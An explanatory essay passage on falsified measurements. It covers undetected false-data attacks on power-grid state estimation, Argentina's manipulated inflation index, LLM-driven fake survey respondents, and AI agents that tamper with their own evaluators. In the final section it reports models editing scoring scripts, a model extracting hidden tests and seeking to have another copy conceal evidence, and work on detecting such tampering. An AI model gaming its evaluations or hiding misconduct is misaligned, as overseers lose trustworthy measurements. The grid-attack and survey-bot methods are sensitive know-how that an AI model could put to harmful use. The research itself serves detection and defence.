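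Because meters have ordinary errors, the operator has to tolerate some mismatch in the readings, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance. If each meter in the small grid has a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.1, an operator who accepts false alarms 5% of the time would set the threshold at about 0.2, and changing one reading from 3 to 4 would almost certainly set off the alarm. If the typical error is 0.5, the threshold rises to about 0.98. The same crude attack would then go undetected about four times in five and still move the estimate of the first angle by 0.67. Liu and colleagues call attacks that exploit this tolerance "generalized" false data injection.

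### How many meters an attacker needs

An attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always introduce some undetected error, whichever meters they are. In the three-meter grid, *m* − *n* is 1, so any two meters are enough. One of Liu and colleagues' standard test networks has 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, so there the guarantee applies only to an attacker who controls more than 800 meters.

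But an attacker who can choose which meters to falsify needs far fewer. In simulations on the same network, changing one angle to a chosen false value took just 10 meters in most cases. Each junction connects to only a few others, so changing its angle affects the expected readings only at that junction, on its lines and at its immediate neighbours. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) also states that undetectable attacks generally require changes to many meters at once, but that the layout of a particular grid may allow one with only a few.

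These attacks took place in simulations, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they would be hard to carry out on a real grid. The attacker needs to know the current *H*, which normally only the control centre knows and which changes whenever maintenance or a fault takes a line out of service. Many meters are inside guarded substations. The linear model is also an approximation that gets worse in large networks, so readings that fit it perfectly may not fit the real grid. Experienced operators might also notice something odd that the program missed.

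The need to know *H* may be the weakest of these obstacles. Genuine readings always follow the pattern that *H* imposes, so an attacker who watches enough of them can work out the pattern without a map of the network. In the small grid, he would soon notice that the third reading is always the first minus the second. Engineers have studied such "blind" attacks for years, and *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (2026) investigates their limits. A blind attacker still has to intercept many readings and start again when the layout of the grid changes.

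### Making the operator discard the truth

An attack can also succeed after a program detects bad data. The program then tries to identify and remove the faulty readings, often by discarding the one furthest from its expected value. Deka, Baldick and Vishwanath (2015), in *Data Attacks on Power Grids*, designed attacks that make the program discard correct readings instead.

For example, an attacker could make two of the three thermometers in an 18°C room read 22°C, while the third still reads 18°C. The average is then 20.67°C. The correct reading is 2.67 degrees from the average and the false ones are each 1.33 degrees from it, so the program removes the correct one. The remaining two readings match, so the alarm stops.

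To avoid the alarm, the attacker would have had to change all three thermometers, but changing two was enough to outvote the third. Deka and colleagues found a similar reduction in simulated grids, where the smallest successful attack was somewhat more than half the size of an undetectable one. Their method also worked on grids where undetectable attacks were impossible. Operators are especially vulnerable if they assume that a cleared alarm means the problem is solved, so a control room should keep the rejected readings and investigate why they differed. If several rejected meters agree with one another, it should send someone to inspect them.

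### What each defence takes for granted

One defence is to protect some meters so well that nobody can change their readings. Undetectable attacks become impossible if the protected meters alone can determine the whole state of the grid, because any false state would disagree with at least one of them. This takes at least as many protected meters as there are unknowns. In the three-meter grid, protecting any two is enough, but if only one is protected, the attacker can still change the other two without being detected. The 300-junction network would need about 300 protected meters, more than a quarter of the total, and they would have to be in the right places.

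This defence assumes that the protection works all the way from the meter to the program. Locking the meter in a cabinet achieves little if the attacker can change the reading on its way to the control centre. The defence also assumes that the program gives more weight to the protected meters than to the others. If it weights them all equally, it may discard a protected reading when several false ones contradict it, as it did with the accurate thermometer.

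Adding more sensors is often cheaper, and each one can increase the number of readings an attacker has to change. In a grid with no redundant meters, the residual is always zero, because some state will fit any set of readings. Liu and colleagues describe earlier research that placed phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly, where they would provide a second source for essential readings that had only one.

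A new sensor adds little if it can be made to fail in the same way and at the same time as the old ones, for example because they all send their readings through one computer. The most useful second sensor has a different owner, a different connection and preferably a different way of measuring. Warming the air at Charles de Gaulle would not have affected the other weather stations around Paris. Polymarket could have checked the Charles de Gaulle readings against those from Le Bourget, but it replaced Charles de Gaulle with Le Bourget instead.

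Comparing sensors won't expose a replay if all their readings come from the same recording, because those readings will agree. To detect a replay, an operator can make small, secret, random changes to the system's controls and check whether the readings respond. Suppose she nudges a pump up or down at random, and each nudge moves the pressure by 0.2 units in the same direction. Random noise in the pressure readings is typically about 1 unit, so she can't see the effect of any single nudge. But she can multiply each nudge (+1 or −1) by the deviation in pressure that follows and average the results. The average will be near 0.2 for live readings and near zero for a recording, because old pressures have no connection with today's nudges. After 400 nudges the average is accurate to about 0.05, so she can tell the two apart with an error rate of roughly 2%.

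Gentler nudges disturb the machinery less but take longer to expose an attack. If she halves their size, she needs four times as many for the same certainty, which gives the attacker more time to do damage. The test also assumes that he can't observe the nudges. If he can, and he knows how the pump behaves, he can add the pump's expected response to his recording.

Secret nudges don't catch false data injection, because an attacker who adds a constant error to live readings leaves the response to each nudge in place. Operators could counter this attack by changing *H*, using equipment that alters how easily power flows along a line. In the three-junction grid, suppose they adjust the line between the first two junctions so that it carries twice as much power for the same difference in angle. If the angles are still 3 and 1, the true readings are now 3, 1 and 4. An attacker who doesn't know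 about the change adds 1 to the first and third readings, as before, and produces 4, 1 and 5. The third reading would have to be 6 to match the other two, so the residual is 0.33 instead of zero. Whether that sets off the alarm depends on how precise the meters are, and the protection lasts only until the attacker learns the new pattern.

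## How are official figures and opinion polls falsified, and how is it found out?

A statistics office can publish a false figure even when every measurement behind it is correct, because officials decide what to count and how to combine the results. A polling firm can publish a false figure unknowingly if some of its respondents are lying or aren't people. Outsiders usually find out by comparing the figure with data the falsifier didn't control, as weather watchers did in Paris. A published falsehood doesn't necessarily change what people believe, though. Argentina's government understated inflation for almost nine years, and many of its citizens corrected for it.

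### Correct prices, false inflation

A consumer price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods and weights each good by its share of household spending. Suppose food and clothing each make up half the basket, and over a year food prices rise 30% and clothing prices rise 10%. Inflation is then 20%. An official who wants a lower figure can cut the weight of food to a quarter, which brings inflation down to 15%. Or he can keep the weights and replace the shop price of food with a price from a government list that has risen only 5%, even if no shop sells at that price. Inflation is then 7.5%. He can also raise last year's index. If the index has gone from 100 to 120, changing the 100 to 108 lowers inflation from 20% to 11%.

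Honest statisticians also change the weights in a price index when spending habits shift, replace products that have disappeared from the shops, and revise old figures when better data arrives. Outsiders can rarely tell from the type of change whether it is fraudulent. They need the reasons for it and the detailed figures behind it, so a statistics office that stops publishing detailed figures deserves suspicion.

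### Argentina's price index

The Argentine government began by pressuring the staff of INDEC, the national statistics institute. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) reports that in 2006 the government asked them to reveal which shops they collected prices from and to introduce automatic substitutions that would reduce the weight of products with high inflation. The government also asked them to use the prices on price-control lists even when the shops they visited didn't stock the goods.

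In early 2007 the government removed senior staff, including Graciela Bevacqua, who led the team that calculated the index. Reported monthly inflation fell from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February. INDEC announced "methodological changes" but never disclosed what they were, and it stopped publishing several of the detailed series. That September it altered the inflation rate for Mendoza province before publishing it, and in May 2008 it dropped a national index built on prices from seven provinces. INDEC's employees had told the public about the tampering early on.

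Even when people knew the index was false, they needed independently collected prices to find the true rate. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, collected prices from the website of the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. His indexes were close to the official ones in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but not in Argentina. Slides by Cavallo (2021), *Real Time Inflation Measurement*, give Argentina's average annual inflation between 2007 and 2011 as 8.5% by the official index and 20.1% by the online one. Over four years at those rates, prices would have risen 39% by the official index and more than doubled by the online one.

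A supermarket's website is an unrepresentative sample of prices, since it leaves out rents, bus fares and corner shops. The best answer to this objection is the comparison with the other four countries. If online prices generally rose faster than other prices, Cavallo's indexes should have shown higher inflation than the official ones in Brazil and Chile too, but they didn't.

Other sources agreed with his. Nine provinces had their own price indexes, and those not aligned with the federal government kept publishing them despite its pressure. Bevacqua started an index that followed INDEC's old method. On average, the unofficial indexes showed inflation about 10 percentage points above the official rate. They were not fully independent, because Bevacqua's figures for 2007 drew on Mendoza's index and on a private firm that may have been Cavallo's, but the provincial offices had collected their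 own prices.

Argentina's government struggled to keep its figures consistent. In December 2012 the official price index showed inflation of about 10%, but INDEC's GDP deflator, which economists use to remove inflation from economic growth, showed about 20%, and its wage data showed pay growing at close to 30%. Cavallo and colleagues explain that the government could not lower the deflator to 10%, because the economy would then have appeared to be growing by more than 15% a year.

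In 2011 the Argentine government fined private consultants 500,000 pesos for refusing to hand over the methods behind their inflation estimates. That May, opposition members of Congress, who were immune from prosecution, began publishing an average of the private estimates, and a judge rejected the fines. In September the government threatened to prosecute the consultants if they kept publishing their own figures. The International Monetary Fund issued a "motion of censure" only in February 2013, six years after the first false index. A replacement index in 2014 matched the unofficial ones for a few months and then diverged again. A new government suspended publication in December 2015.

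### Who believed the official number?

Few Argentine households seem to have believed the official inflation figures. Since August 2006, Torcuato Di Tella University had been asking a national sample what inflation they expected. After the figures from INDEC, the national statistics institute, diverged from unofficial estimates, people's expectations followed the latter.

Those answers don't show whether people ignored the official index or corrected it. To find out, Cavallo and colleagues ran an experiment with 3,138 people in an online survey in December 2012. Some respondents received no information. Each of the others read one sentence giving annual inflation as 10%, 20% or 30%, according to either an official or an unofficial indicator. The researchers did not have to invent anything, since INDEC's inconsistent statistics covered all three numbers and so did the unofficial ones. (A think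 tank close to the government supplied the unofficial 10%.)

People who read a lower official figure gave lower estimates of inflation, so they were not ignoring INDEC. But they reacted to an official 10% much as others did to an unofficial 20%, and to an official 20% much as others did to an unofficial 30%. They had apparently learned that the official rate was about ten points too low and added the ten points back. Cavallo and colleagues describe this with a formula for a reader's new estimate of inflation:

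$$\pi_1=(1-\omega_1-\omega_2)\,\pi_0+\omega_1u+\omega_2(o'-b_0)$$

Here *π*₀ is her earlier estimate, *u* the unofficial figure and *o′* the published official one. The bias she expects in the official figure is *b*₀, which is negative if she thinks officials understate inflation. The weights *ω*₁ and *ω*₂ depend on how precise she considers each source. Suppose she starts at 22%, sees an unofficial 24% and an official 10%, and gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.3. If she trusts the government, her new estimate is 19.2%. If she expects a bias of −10 points, it is 22.2%, so the government has gained nothing by publishing a false figure.

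Readers can make this correction only if they know roughly how large the falsification is, and victims of hidden tampering do not. The respondents were also unusually likely to know. About 61% had a college degree, compared with 16% of the population, and only 24% had voted for President Cristina Kirchner, who won 54% of the vote nationally. Reweighting the sample to match the country gave similar results, but the experiment is still better evidence about educated city dwellers than about the government's supporters.

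The falsification may have backfired. Between September 2008 and July 2009, inflation fell by 13 points according to unofficial estimates, but the inflation households expected fell by only 7. In the first half of 2013, the unofficial rate fell by 5 points while expectations rose by 1. Cavallo and colleagues raise the possibility that years of manipulated statistics had made people slow to believe good news about inflation. They cannot prove it, and recession and price controls make both periods harder to interpret.

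People can also correct for a bias that isn't there. In an American survey that Cavallo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents did not trust official inflation statistics, and their average inflation forecast was 50% higher than that of respondents who did. Distrust may not be the cause, but the comparison fits the earlier point that suspicion can make accurate figures less persuasive.

Lenders adjusted too, so the price of Argentina's inflation-linked bonds quickly fell and the government had to pay more to borrow, including 15% on debt it sold to Venezuela in 2008. The false index still saved it money on existing bonds, because their payments depended on the published number whether or not anyone believed it. The saving was smaller than it looked, since the government's own pension funds held most of the bonds. The government also falsified GDP, partly to avoid payments on a bond that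 paid out only if growth reached a certain rate. Someone who falsifies a figure for money may not need to fool anybody if the payment depends only on the recorded figure, as it does in a bet on an airport thermometer.

### Night lights and first digits

Rival indexes were possible in Argentina because it had supermarket websites, defiant provinces and an opposition in Congress. Under a harsher government, nobody may be able to publish one, and economists then have to look for evidence of economic activity that officials can't easily alter. One example is the light that satellites record at night, which tends to increase as an economy grows.

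Suppose that in democracies, a 10% increase in the light detected by satellites usually accompanies a 3% increase in GDP, but autocracies with the same increase in light report 4%. Their reported growth would be a third higher than expected from the light. This is evidence of exaggeration only if the same real growth produces the same light in both groups, and it may not. A country that brings electricity to its villages gains a lot of light but perhaps little output, and one that grows by selling software may barely get brighter. New street lamps can also change what a satellite detects even if the economy doesn't change. A gap across many countries and years is therefore more informative than one government's figure for one year.

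Digit tests need nothing except the published numbers. The best known relies on Benford's law, according to which the share of numbers beginning with the digit *d* is

$$\log_{10}\left(1+\frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Under Benford's law, about 30% of numbers begin with the digit 1 and under 5% begin with 9. Steady growth produces this pattern. A town of 100 people that grows by 10% a year takes more than seven years to reach 200, but only about one year to go from 900 to 1,000, so its population begins with a 1 for much longer than with a 9.

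People who invent numbers often spread the first digits too evenly. Among 900 genuine figures that follow Benford's law, about 271 should begin with 1, typically varying by 14 either way by chance. If someone made up all 900 with evenly spread first digits, only about 100 would begin with 1, and the fraud would be obvious. If they made up just 45, the count would drop by only eight or nine, which is well within the normal variation.

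Benford's law applies to numbers that range widely in size, and an auditor who uses it on other numbers can accuse honest people. Argentina's true annual inflation moved between 15% and 30% in these years, so nearly every accurate rate began with a 1 or a 2, and the accurate figures would have failed the test. Shop prices can fail too, because many are set just below 10 or 100 and so begin with 9 more often than the law predicts. The test also misses anyone who multiplies all their figures by the same factor, because this preserves the pattern. It is more useful as a reason to examine a large body of data more closely. Cavallo and colleagues mention a 2013 study in which Tomasz Michalski and Gilles Stoltz used similar statistical regularities to argue that countries seem to manipulate economic data systematically.

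### The religious revival that wasn't

Opinion polls can be falsified by the people who answer them. Many polling firms use opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys, usually for small payments. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, published a report called *The Quiet Revival* based on two such polls by YouGov. In these polls, monthly churchgoing in England and Wales appeared to have risen from 8% of adults in 2018 to 12% in 2024, and from 4% to 16% among people aged 18 to 24. *No miraculous rebirth of UK churchgoing, polling firm admits* (Lamb, 2026) describes how evangelical churches and commentators embraced the news. In March 2026 YouGov admitted that the second poll contained fraudulent respondents, and the Bible Society withdrew the report.

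Careless false answers can distort even a poll of 13,146 people, and they distort figures for uncommon behaviour more than most others. If 8% of genuine respondents go to church and half of the fraudulent ones claim to, a sample that is about a tenth fraudulent will give a result of 12%. YouGov told CNN that trying to reach young people and ethnic minorities, who are harder to recruit, had made the survey more vulnerable. In its *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study*, YouGov put the effect at "a few points" on the key result and admitted that it had not used some of its anti-fraud measures properly.

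Two months before the withdrawal, Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* (2026) compared opt-in polls, which cheats can join, with surveys that select people at random and don't take volunteers. In the Labour Force Survey, which covers more than 50,000 people in a typical quarter, the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who called themselves Christian fell from 37% in early 2018 to 28% in summer 2025.

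The statement CNN quoted did not blame AI, and there are older explanations. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman describes a global trade in survey-taking and says that what looked like bots were people abroad with little English who wanted the fee. Whoever filled in YouGov's survey probably had no interest in British churches, but their answers misled a good part of the British press about religion.

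### An AI system that takes surveys

AI could make such fraud much cheaper and let someone push the results toward a chosen answer. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that uses a language model to answer surveys as an invented American. The program gives the model an age, race, education, income, state and party, and reminds it of its earlier answers so that it stays consistent. Other software imitates human reading times and mouse movements, and types the answers with plausible mistakes.

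Survey firms use attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, to screen out people who aren't reading the questions. Westwood gave a language model 20 different checks, 300 times each, and had it play a new invented person each time. It passed 99.8% of them. It also refused nearly all tasks that would have exposed it as a model, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. When a question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17.

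Westwood then added a single instruction for his invented respondents to give answers favourable to the Republican Party. The share choosing the Republican candidate for 2028 rose from 38% to 97%. Their declared party membership hardly changed, so a pollster checking the mix of Democrats and Republicans would have noticed nothing. Westwood calculated that adding 10 to 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. He estimated that each response would cost five cents, or $2.60 for 52.

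Those numbers are so small mainly because the race was close. In a poll of 1,600 people, roughly the average size of the seven, a one-point lead amounts to 16 people, and 17 extra respondents for the other side reverse it. Reversing a ten-point lead would take more than 160. When the true lead is one point, chance alone puts the wrong candidate ahead in about a third of polls this size. Averaging many polls tends to cancel out these chance errors, but not deliberate errors in one direction. In Westwood's simulation of ten polls in a close race, adding fewer than 30 false respondents to each of five polls made a narrow lead look like a tie.

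He did not insert any respondents into a real poll, and to save time he generated most of the answers without filling in web forms. He notes that an attacker would also need to have accounts on a survey panel and be selected for the right poll.

The model could bias research even without instructions to do so. Westwood repeated an experiment on whether people are more willing to support a military strike on a non-democracy than on a democracy. The AI respondents guessed the purpose of the study in over 84% of trials. Of those asked about a non-democracy, 57% supported the strike, compared with 23% of those asked about a democracy. Among human respondents in an earlier study, the figures were 50% and 41%. A researcher whose sample included many such AI respondents would see his theory confirmed and have little reason to question the data.

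### How common are they?

The best evidence so far comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same survey to 211 people in person and to users of seven online platforms. The survey included 12 tests for AI, and five proved useful because people rarely failed them and commercial AI agents often did. One measured typing rhythm, and another hid an instruction in transparent text that only a machine would read. The table gives the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five.

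| Source of respondents | Failed a test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Amazon's Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The platform samples had only 76 to 205 people each, and the difference between Prolific and the people tested in person could be due to chance. Some of those who failed were probably humans who pasted in text or looked things up. Even so, a researcher using the worst platform would have to doubt two in five responses.

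These tests caught every agent that ran a strengthened version of Westwood's prompt on its own. His attention checks did much worse, though the new result covers only his prompt and not his software for imitating human typing. The tests also caught all six agents that outside experts had built without seeing the survey. A seventh expert, who knew all five tests, built an agent that was never detected, although it skipped the reCAPTCHA test for legal reasons. This agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, for which the platform would have paid $1.

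Zhang, Walatka and colleagues take this as a sign that few such agents are at work, since they would lose money. The argument is convincing for people who cheat for the fee, but much weaker for a government or campaign that wants to move a poll, because 52 responses at $6.23 each would cost $324. Such an attacker would find it harder to learn the tests in advance and get enough accounts into the sample than to pay that sum.

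Other figures in this debate are higher because they measure copying and pasting or the use of AI, not how many respondents are machines. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in one pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Westwood cites a survey in which 34% of a Prolific sample admitted using AI to answer such questions. People who ask a chatbot to polish a paragraph may still hold the opinions they tick elsewhere in the survey.

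Surveys that anyone can open are more vulnerable to falsification than panels. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that researchers shared through social media and professional groups in September 2025, expecting about 60 responses. After three weeks they had 32. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had written most of the responses.

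Survey firms and researchers connected with them say that Westwood exaggerated. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accuse him of mixing up separate risks. The journal PNAS, which had published his paper, rejected their reply in May. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that concluded "not yet". That study also had Prolific employees among its authors, though an outside specialist called it "rigorous". The polling firm Verasight argued in *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) that solutions exist. These companies sell survey responses, so their reassurances deserve some caution, but the independent figures for Prolific and Verasight are among the lowest in the table.

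Harder puzzles are a poor defence, since they also exclude people with less education or weaker English. Checking identity documents helps establish who opened the survey, but that person can still have a machine answer it. Westwood thinks polls that draw phone numbers or addresses at random are probably immune. If a pollster picks 1,600 addresses out of 100 million, someone who controls 1,000 of them has less than a 2% chance of receiving even one invitation. Such polls are slow and expensive, so most firms will keep using panels. They could still run an occasional random sample on the same questions, and wait to announce a finding such as a religious revival until the panel and the random sample both show it.

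## Can an AI system falsify the measurements by which people judge it?

AI systems can falsify the measurements by which people judge them, and some have done so in tests. In half of the runs of one experiment, small language models changed the program that scored them. The researchers caught this because they could compute the true score themselves. Falsification is much harder to detect when every measurement looks good and nobody can check what really happened, and no known method detects it reliably in such cases.

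### Why training can reward a false measurement

In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model attempt a task many times, scores each attempt with a measurement, such as whether a program passes its tests, and uses an algorithm to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose a model is learning to repair software. When it tries to repair the software, it passes the tests 30% of the time. Occasionally it edits the tests instead, and then it passes 90% of the time. The algorithm receives only the scores, so it reinforces editing the tests more strongly than repairing the software. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as the model edits the tests often enough during training for the algorithm to reinforce it.

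A score can also mislead when nobody has tampered with it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. The points counter worked properly, but the designers had chosen a poor measure of racing. The paper treats this and tampering as one problem, in which the reward an agent observes differs from the reward its designers intended.

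An agent can't solve this problem by studying its rewards more carefully. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot gets the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. Suppose the sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Those readings may be correct or reversed, and the robot would observe the same thing in both cases. If it spends a share *p* of its time in the shower, its true reward is *p* per hour in the first case and 1 − *p* in the second. The best strategy for each case would get 1, so the robot falls short by 1 − *p* or by *p*. The larger of these is at least ½ for any *p*, and the worst strategy falls short by 1.

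Everitt and colleagues prove the general version. If π is the agent's strategy, μ is a possible world and Reg is the shortfall, which researchers call regret, then

$$\max_{\mu}\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi'}\max_{\mu}\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi')$$

In the worst case, the best strategy does at most twice as well as the worst one. The theorem assumes that any pattern of corruption is possible, which is extreme, because designers usually know something about how their sensors fail. But even in an easier problem that the paper considers, with a limited number of corrupt situations and plenty of good outcomes, agents that used Bayesian reasoning to correct for corruption could do almost as badly as possible.

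Giving the robot different data helps more than improving its reasoning. The robot normally learns the shower's value from a reading taken there, where the sensor fails. If it can learn about the shower while it is somewhere else, it no longer depends only on the broken sensor, just as investigators in Paris could check readings against neighbouring weather stations. Everitt and colleagues compared several ways of doing this and judged two to be the safest: learning values from stories, and semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets feedback on only some situations. Such data can sometimes completely remove the effect of systematic sensor errors. Learning from a supervisor's actions is riskier, because the agent may misread an action as a sign that the supervisor wants to stay where she is.

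The paper's other remedy is to have the agent choose at random among many options that look good. Suppose 1,000 options look good, ten of them only because of a faulty sensor. An agent choosing at random picks one of those ten 1% of the time, while an agent that always takes the highest reading may pick one every time. The remedy stops working if most of the options that look good do so only because of faulty readings.

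### Agents that changed their own scores

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) is the source of reports that AI agents tamper with their evaluator about half the time. The researchers asked language models to improve small machine-learning programs, such as one that assesses credit risk, and left the script that computes the score where the models could edit it. The instructions asked for a better score and did not suggest tampering. In half of the runs, the model changed how the script computed or reported the score. The altered scripts' scores tended to be well above the true ones.

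The figure of one half is weak evidence about current agents. The two models tested were TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a version of Qwen1.5 (seven billion), both tiny and outdated by 2026. Each model ran as two differently designed agents, and the paper doesn't give separate rates for the two designs. The result would also have been exactly one half if one design had always changed the script and the other never had. Atinafu and Cohen say the result depends on their prompts and tasks.

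To prevent this, the researchers computed the score with a clean copy of the script that the agent could not reach. Successful tampering necessarily fell to zero, because the agent's edits no longer affected the score. The median run took 25% to 31% longer. Attack programs that the researchers had written to read the test answers still succeeded every time, until the researchers also blocked access to the files containing the answers.

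*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines agents that repeatedly rewrite their harness, the software that runs a language model and connects it to its tools, and keep the versions that score best. In some of these systems, the harness includes the code that measures and records the results. An agent could change two lines of that code to replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before the program saves it, and later versions would inherit the change.

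Wang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to audit the published records of four self-improving systems and one automated research system. It flagged tampering in 18.3% of the rounds in one system and 84.6% in another. In the two systems with the longest runs, some changes it flagged in the first ten rounds remained after 80 to 100 rounds. The best final agents contained an average of 5.2 flagged changes in one of these two systems and 3.5 in the other.

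These rates may be much too high. When the researchers planted edits to test the auditor, it found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. A round can contain many edits, and if ten harmless edits each had an independent 6.3% chance of a false alarm, the auditor would flag 48% of clean rounds. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms than the planted harmless edits, which the researchers designed to resemble tampering. Their definition of tampering is also broad. It doesn't require intent or a higher score, and it includes faults such as incomplete or wrongly attributed records. Some of the tampering is certainly real, since the researchers identified examples by hand, but the audit doesn't reliably measure how common it is.

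### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating by a leading commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, has already left outside testers unsure what the model can do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested it on software tasks before its release. METR reports a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person, which may differ greatly from how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*).

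METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. This resembles stealing an answer sheet more than altering a grade, but in both cases the score stops measuring ability. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

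| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the tester leaves out the five tasks. The tester can't tell from any of these figures how many of the five the model could have solved honestly. In METR's case, leaving out the cheating also removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks.

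According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a horizon of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. One of 270 hours would be far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust, but it still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. Because its own measurement had failed, it had to base this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other test results supplied by OpenAI, Sol's developer.

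OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated so openly. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the misconduct, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence, so METR thought the monitoring would probably catch more dangerous tendencies too. METR would worry more if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable, but it means testers can't tell from a clean record alone whether a model is honest or hides its cheating well.

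### The diamond in the vault

METR's staff could recognise the cheating they found. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered what people could do if an AI system's actions were too complicated for them to follow. They imagined a vault full of sensors and machinery, run by an AI system whose job is to protect a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another part searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people, and the system carries it out.

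A video of a safe diamond looks good, but so does a convincing fake or a video from a tampered camera, so the search does not favor the real diamond. However, to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the system must in some way represent the tampering. Researchers call this latent knowledge, which is what a model represents internally about the world, whether or not it reports it.

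People could try to solve this by training the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", but they can mark the answers only in cases simple enough for them to be sure of the truth. Two kinds of "reporter" would get full marks on those cases. The direct translator, as Christiano and colleagues call it, converts what the system represents into human language. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video.

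| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody took the diamond | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief took it openly | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief took it and faked the video | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

If the training cases resemble only the first two rows, the reporters get the same marks. If the people marking the answers sometimes make mistakes, the simulator gets better marks because it repeats their mistakes.

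Adding cameras would make tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues recommend it. But they don't want to depend on it, because a capable enough search might find actions that fool every sensor at once, much as a coordinated attack on a power grid passes the residual test. They also think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to guard a diamond against the system that is supposed to protect it.

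### What correct feedback can't guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the vault problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the system considers most probable. A system with poor information can give an honest answer that is wrong. But if a system observes enough to determine the truth, and is capable enough to work it out, its answers are honest exactly when they are true. In that case, a developer who rewards true answers also rewards honest ones.

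This works only where the developer can recognise a true answer. In the paper's running example, a system answers questions about the weather from a station's report. Suppose the station's wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. The system scores best by giving its real estimate of the wind if the developers check answers against a second station, but by answering "no wind" if they check against the jammed gauge. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in a pattern that the system can learn, every system that performs optimally in training will be dishonest.

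Their impossibility theorem covers evaluators who never make a mistake during training but would make some in other conditions. For example, an engineer might label every simple program correctly but later miss a subtle bug. Training may then produce a system that predicts the engineer's verdict instead of one that reports its own belief. The two systems behave identically throughout training, so no score based on behaviour can distinguish them. The robot's two possible worlds posed the same difficulty, because they produced identical readings.

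The title is broader than the theorem, which rests on assumptions that fit real systems to different degrees:

- *The evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside training.* This is true of nearly every human evaluator, and of automated tests too.
- *The system performs optimally, whatever the conditions.* No real system does. A real model might fail to learn the evaluator's rare mistakes, and so remain more honest than the theory predicts.
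- *Training is equally ready to produce any system that performs optimally.* Real training methods find some solutions more easily than others. A translator might be easier to learn, because the system already has the information, but nobody has shown that training favours it.
- *The system and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables.* This makes the problem easier than it really is, so dropping the assumption would probably not help developers.

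The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that training will succeed, but it doesn't estimate how often training would fail. It applies only to training that evaluates a system by its behaviour. Developers could try to use evidence from inside the model, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a direction for research.

### Looking for tampering inside the model

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had already tested this idea by building four datasets in which several measurements can all be positive even when the true answer is no (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*).

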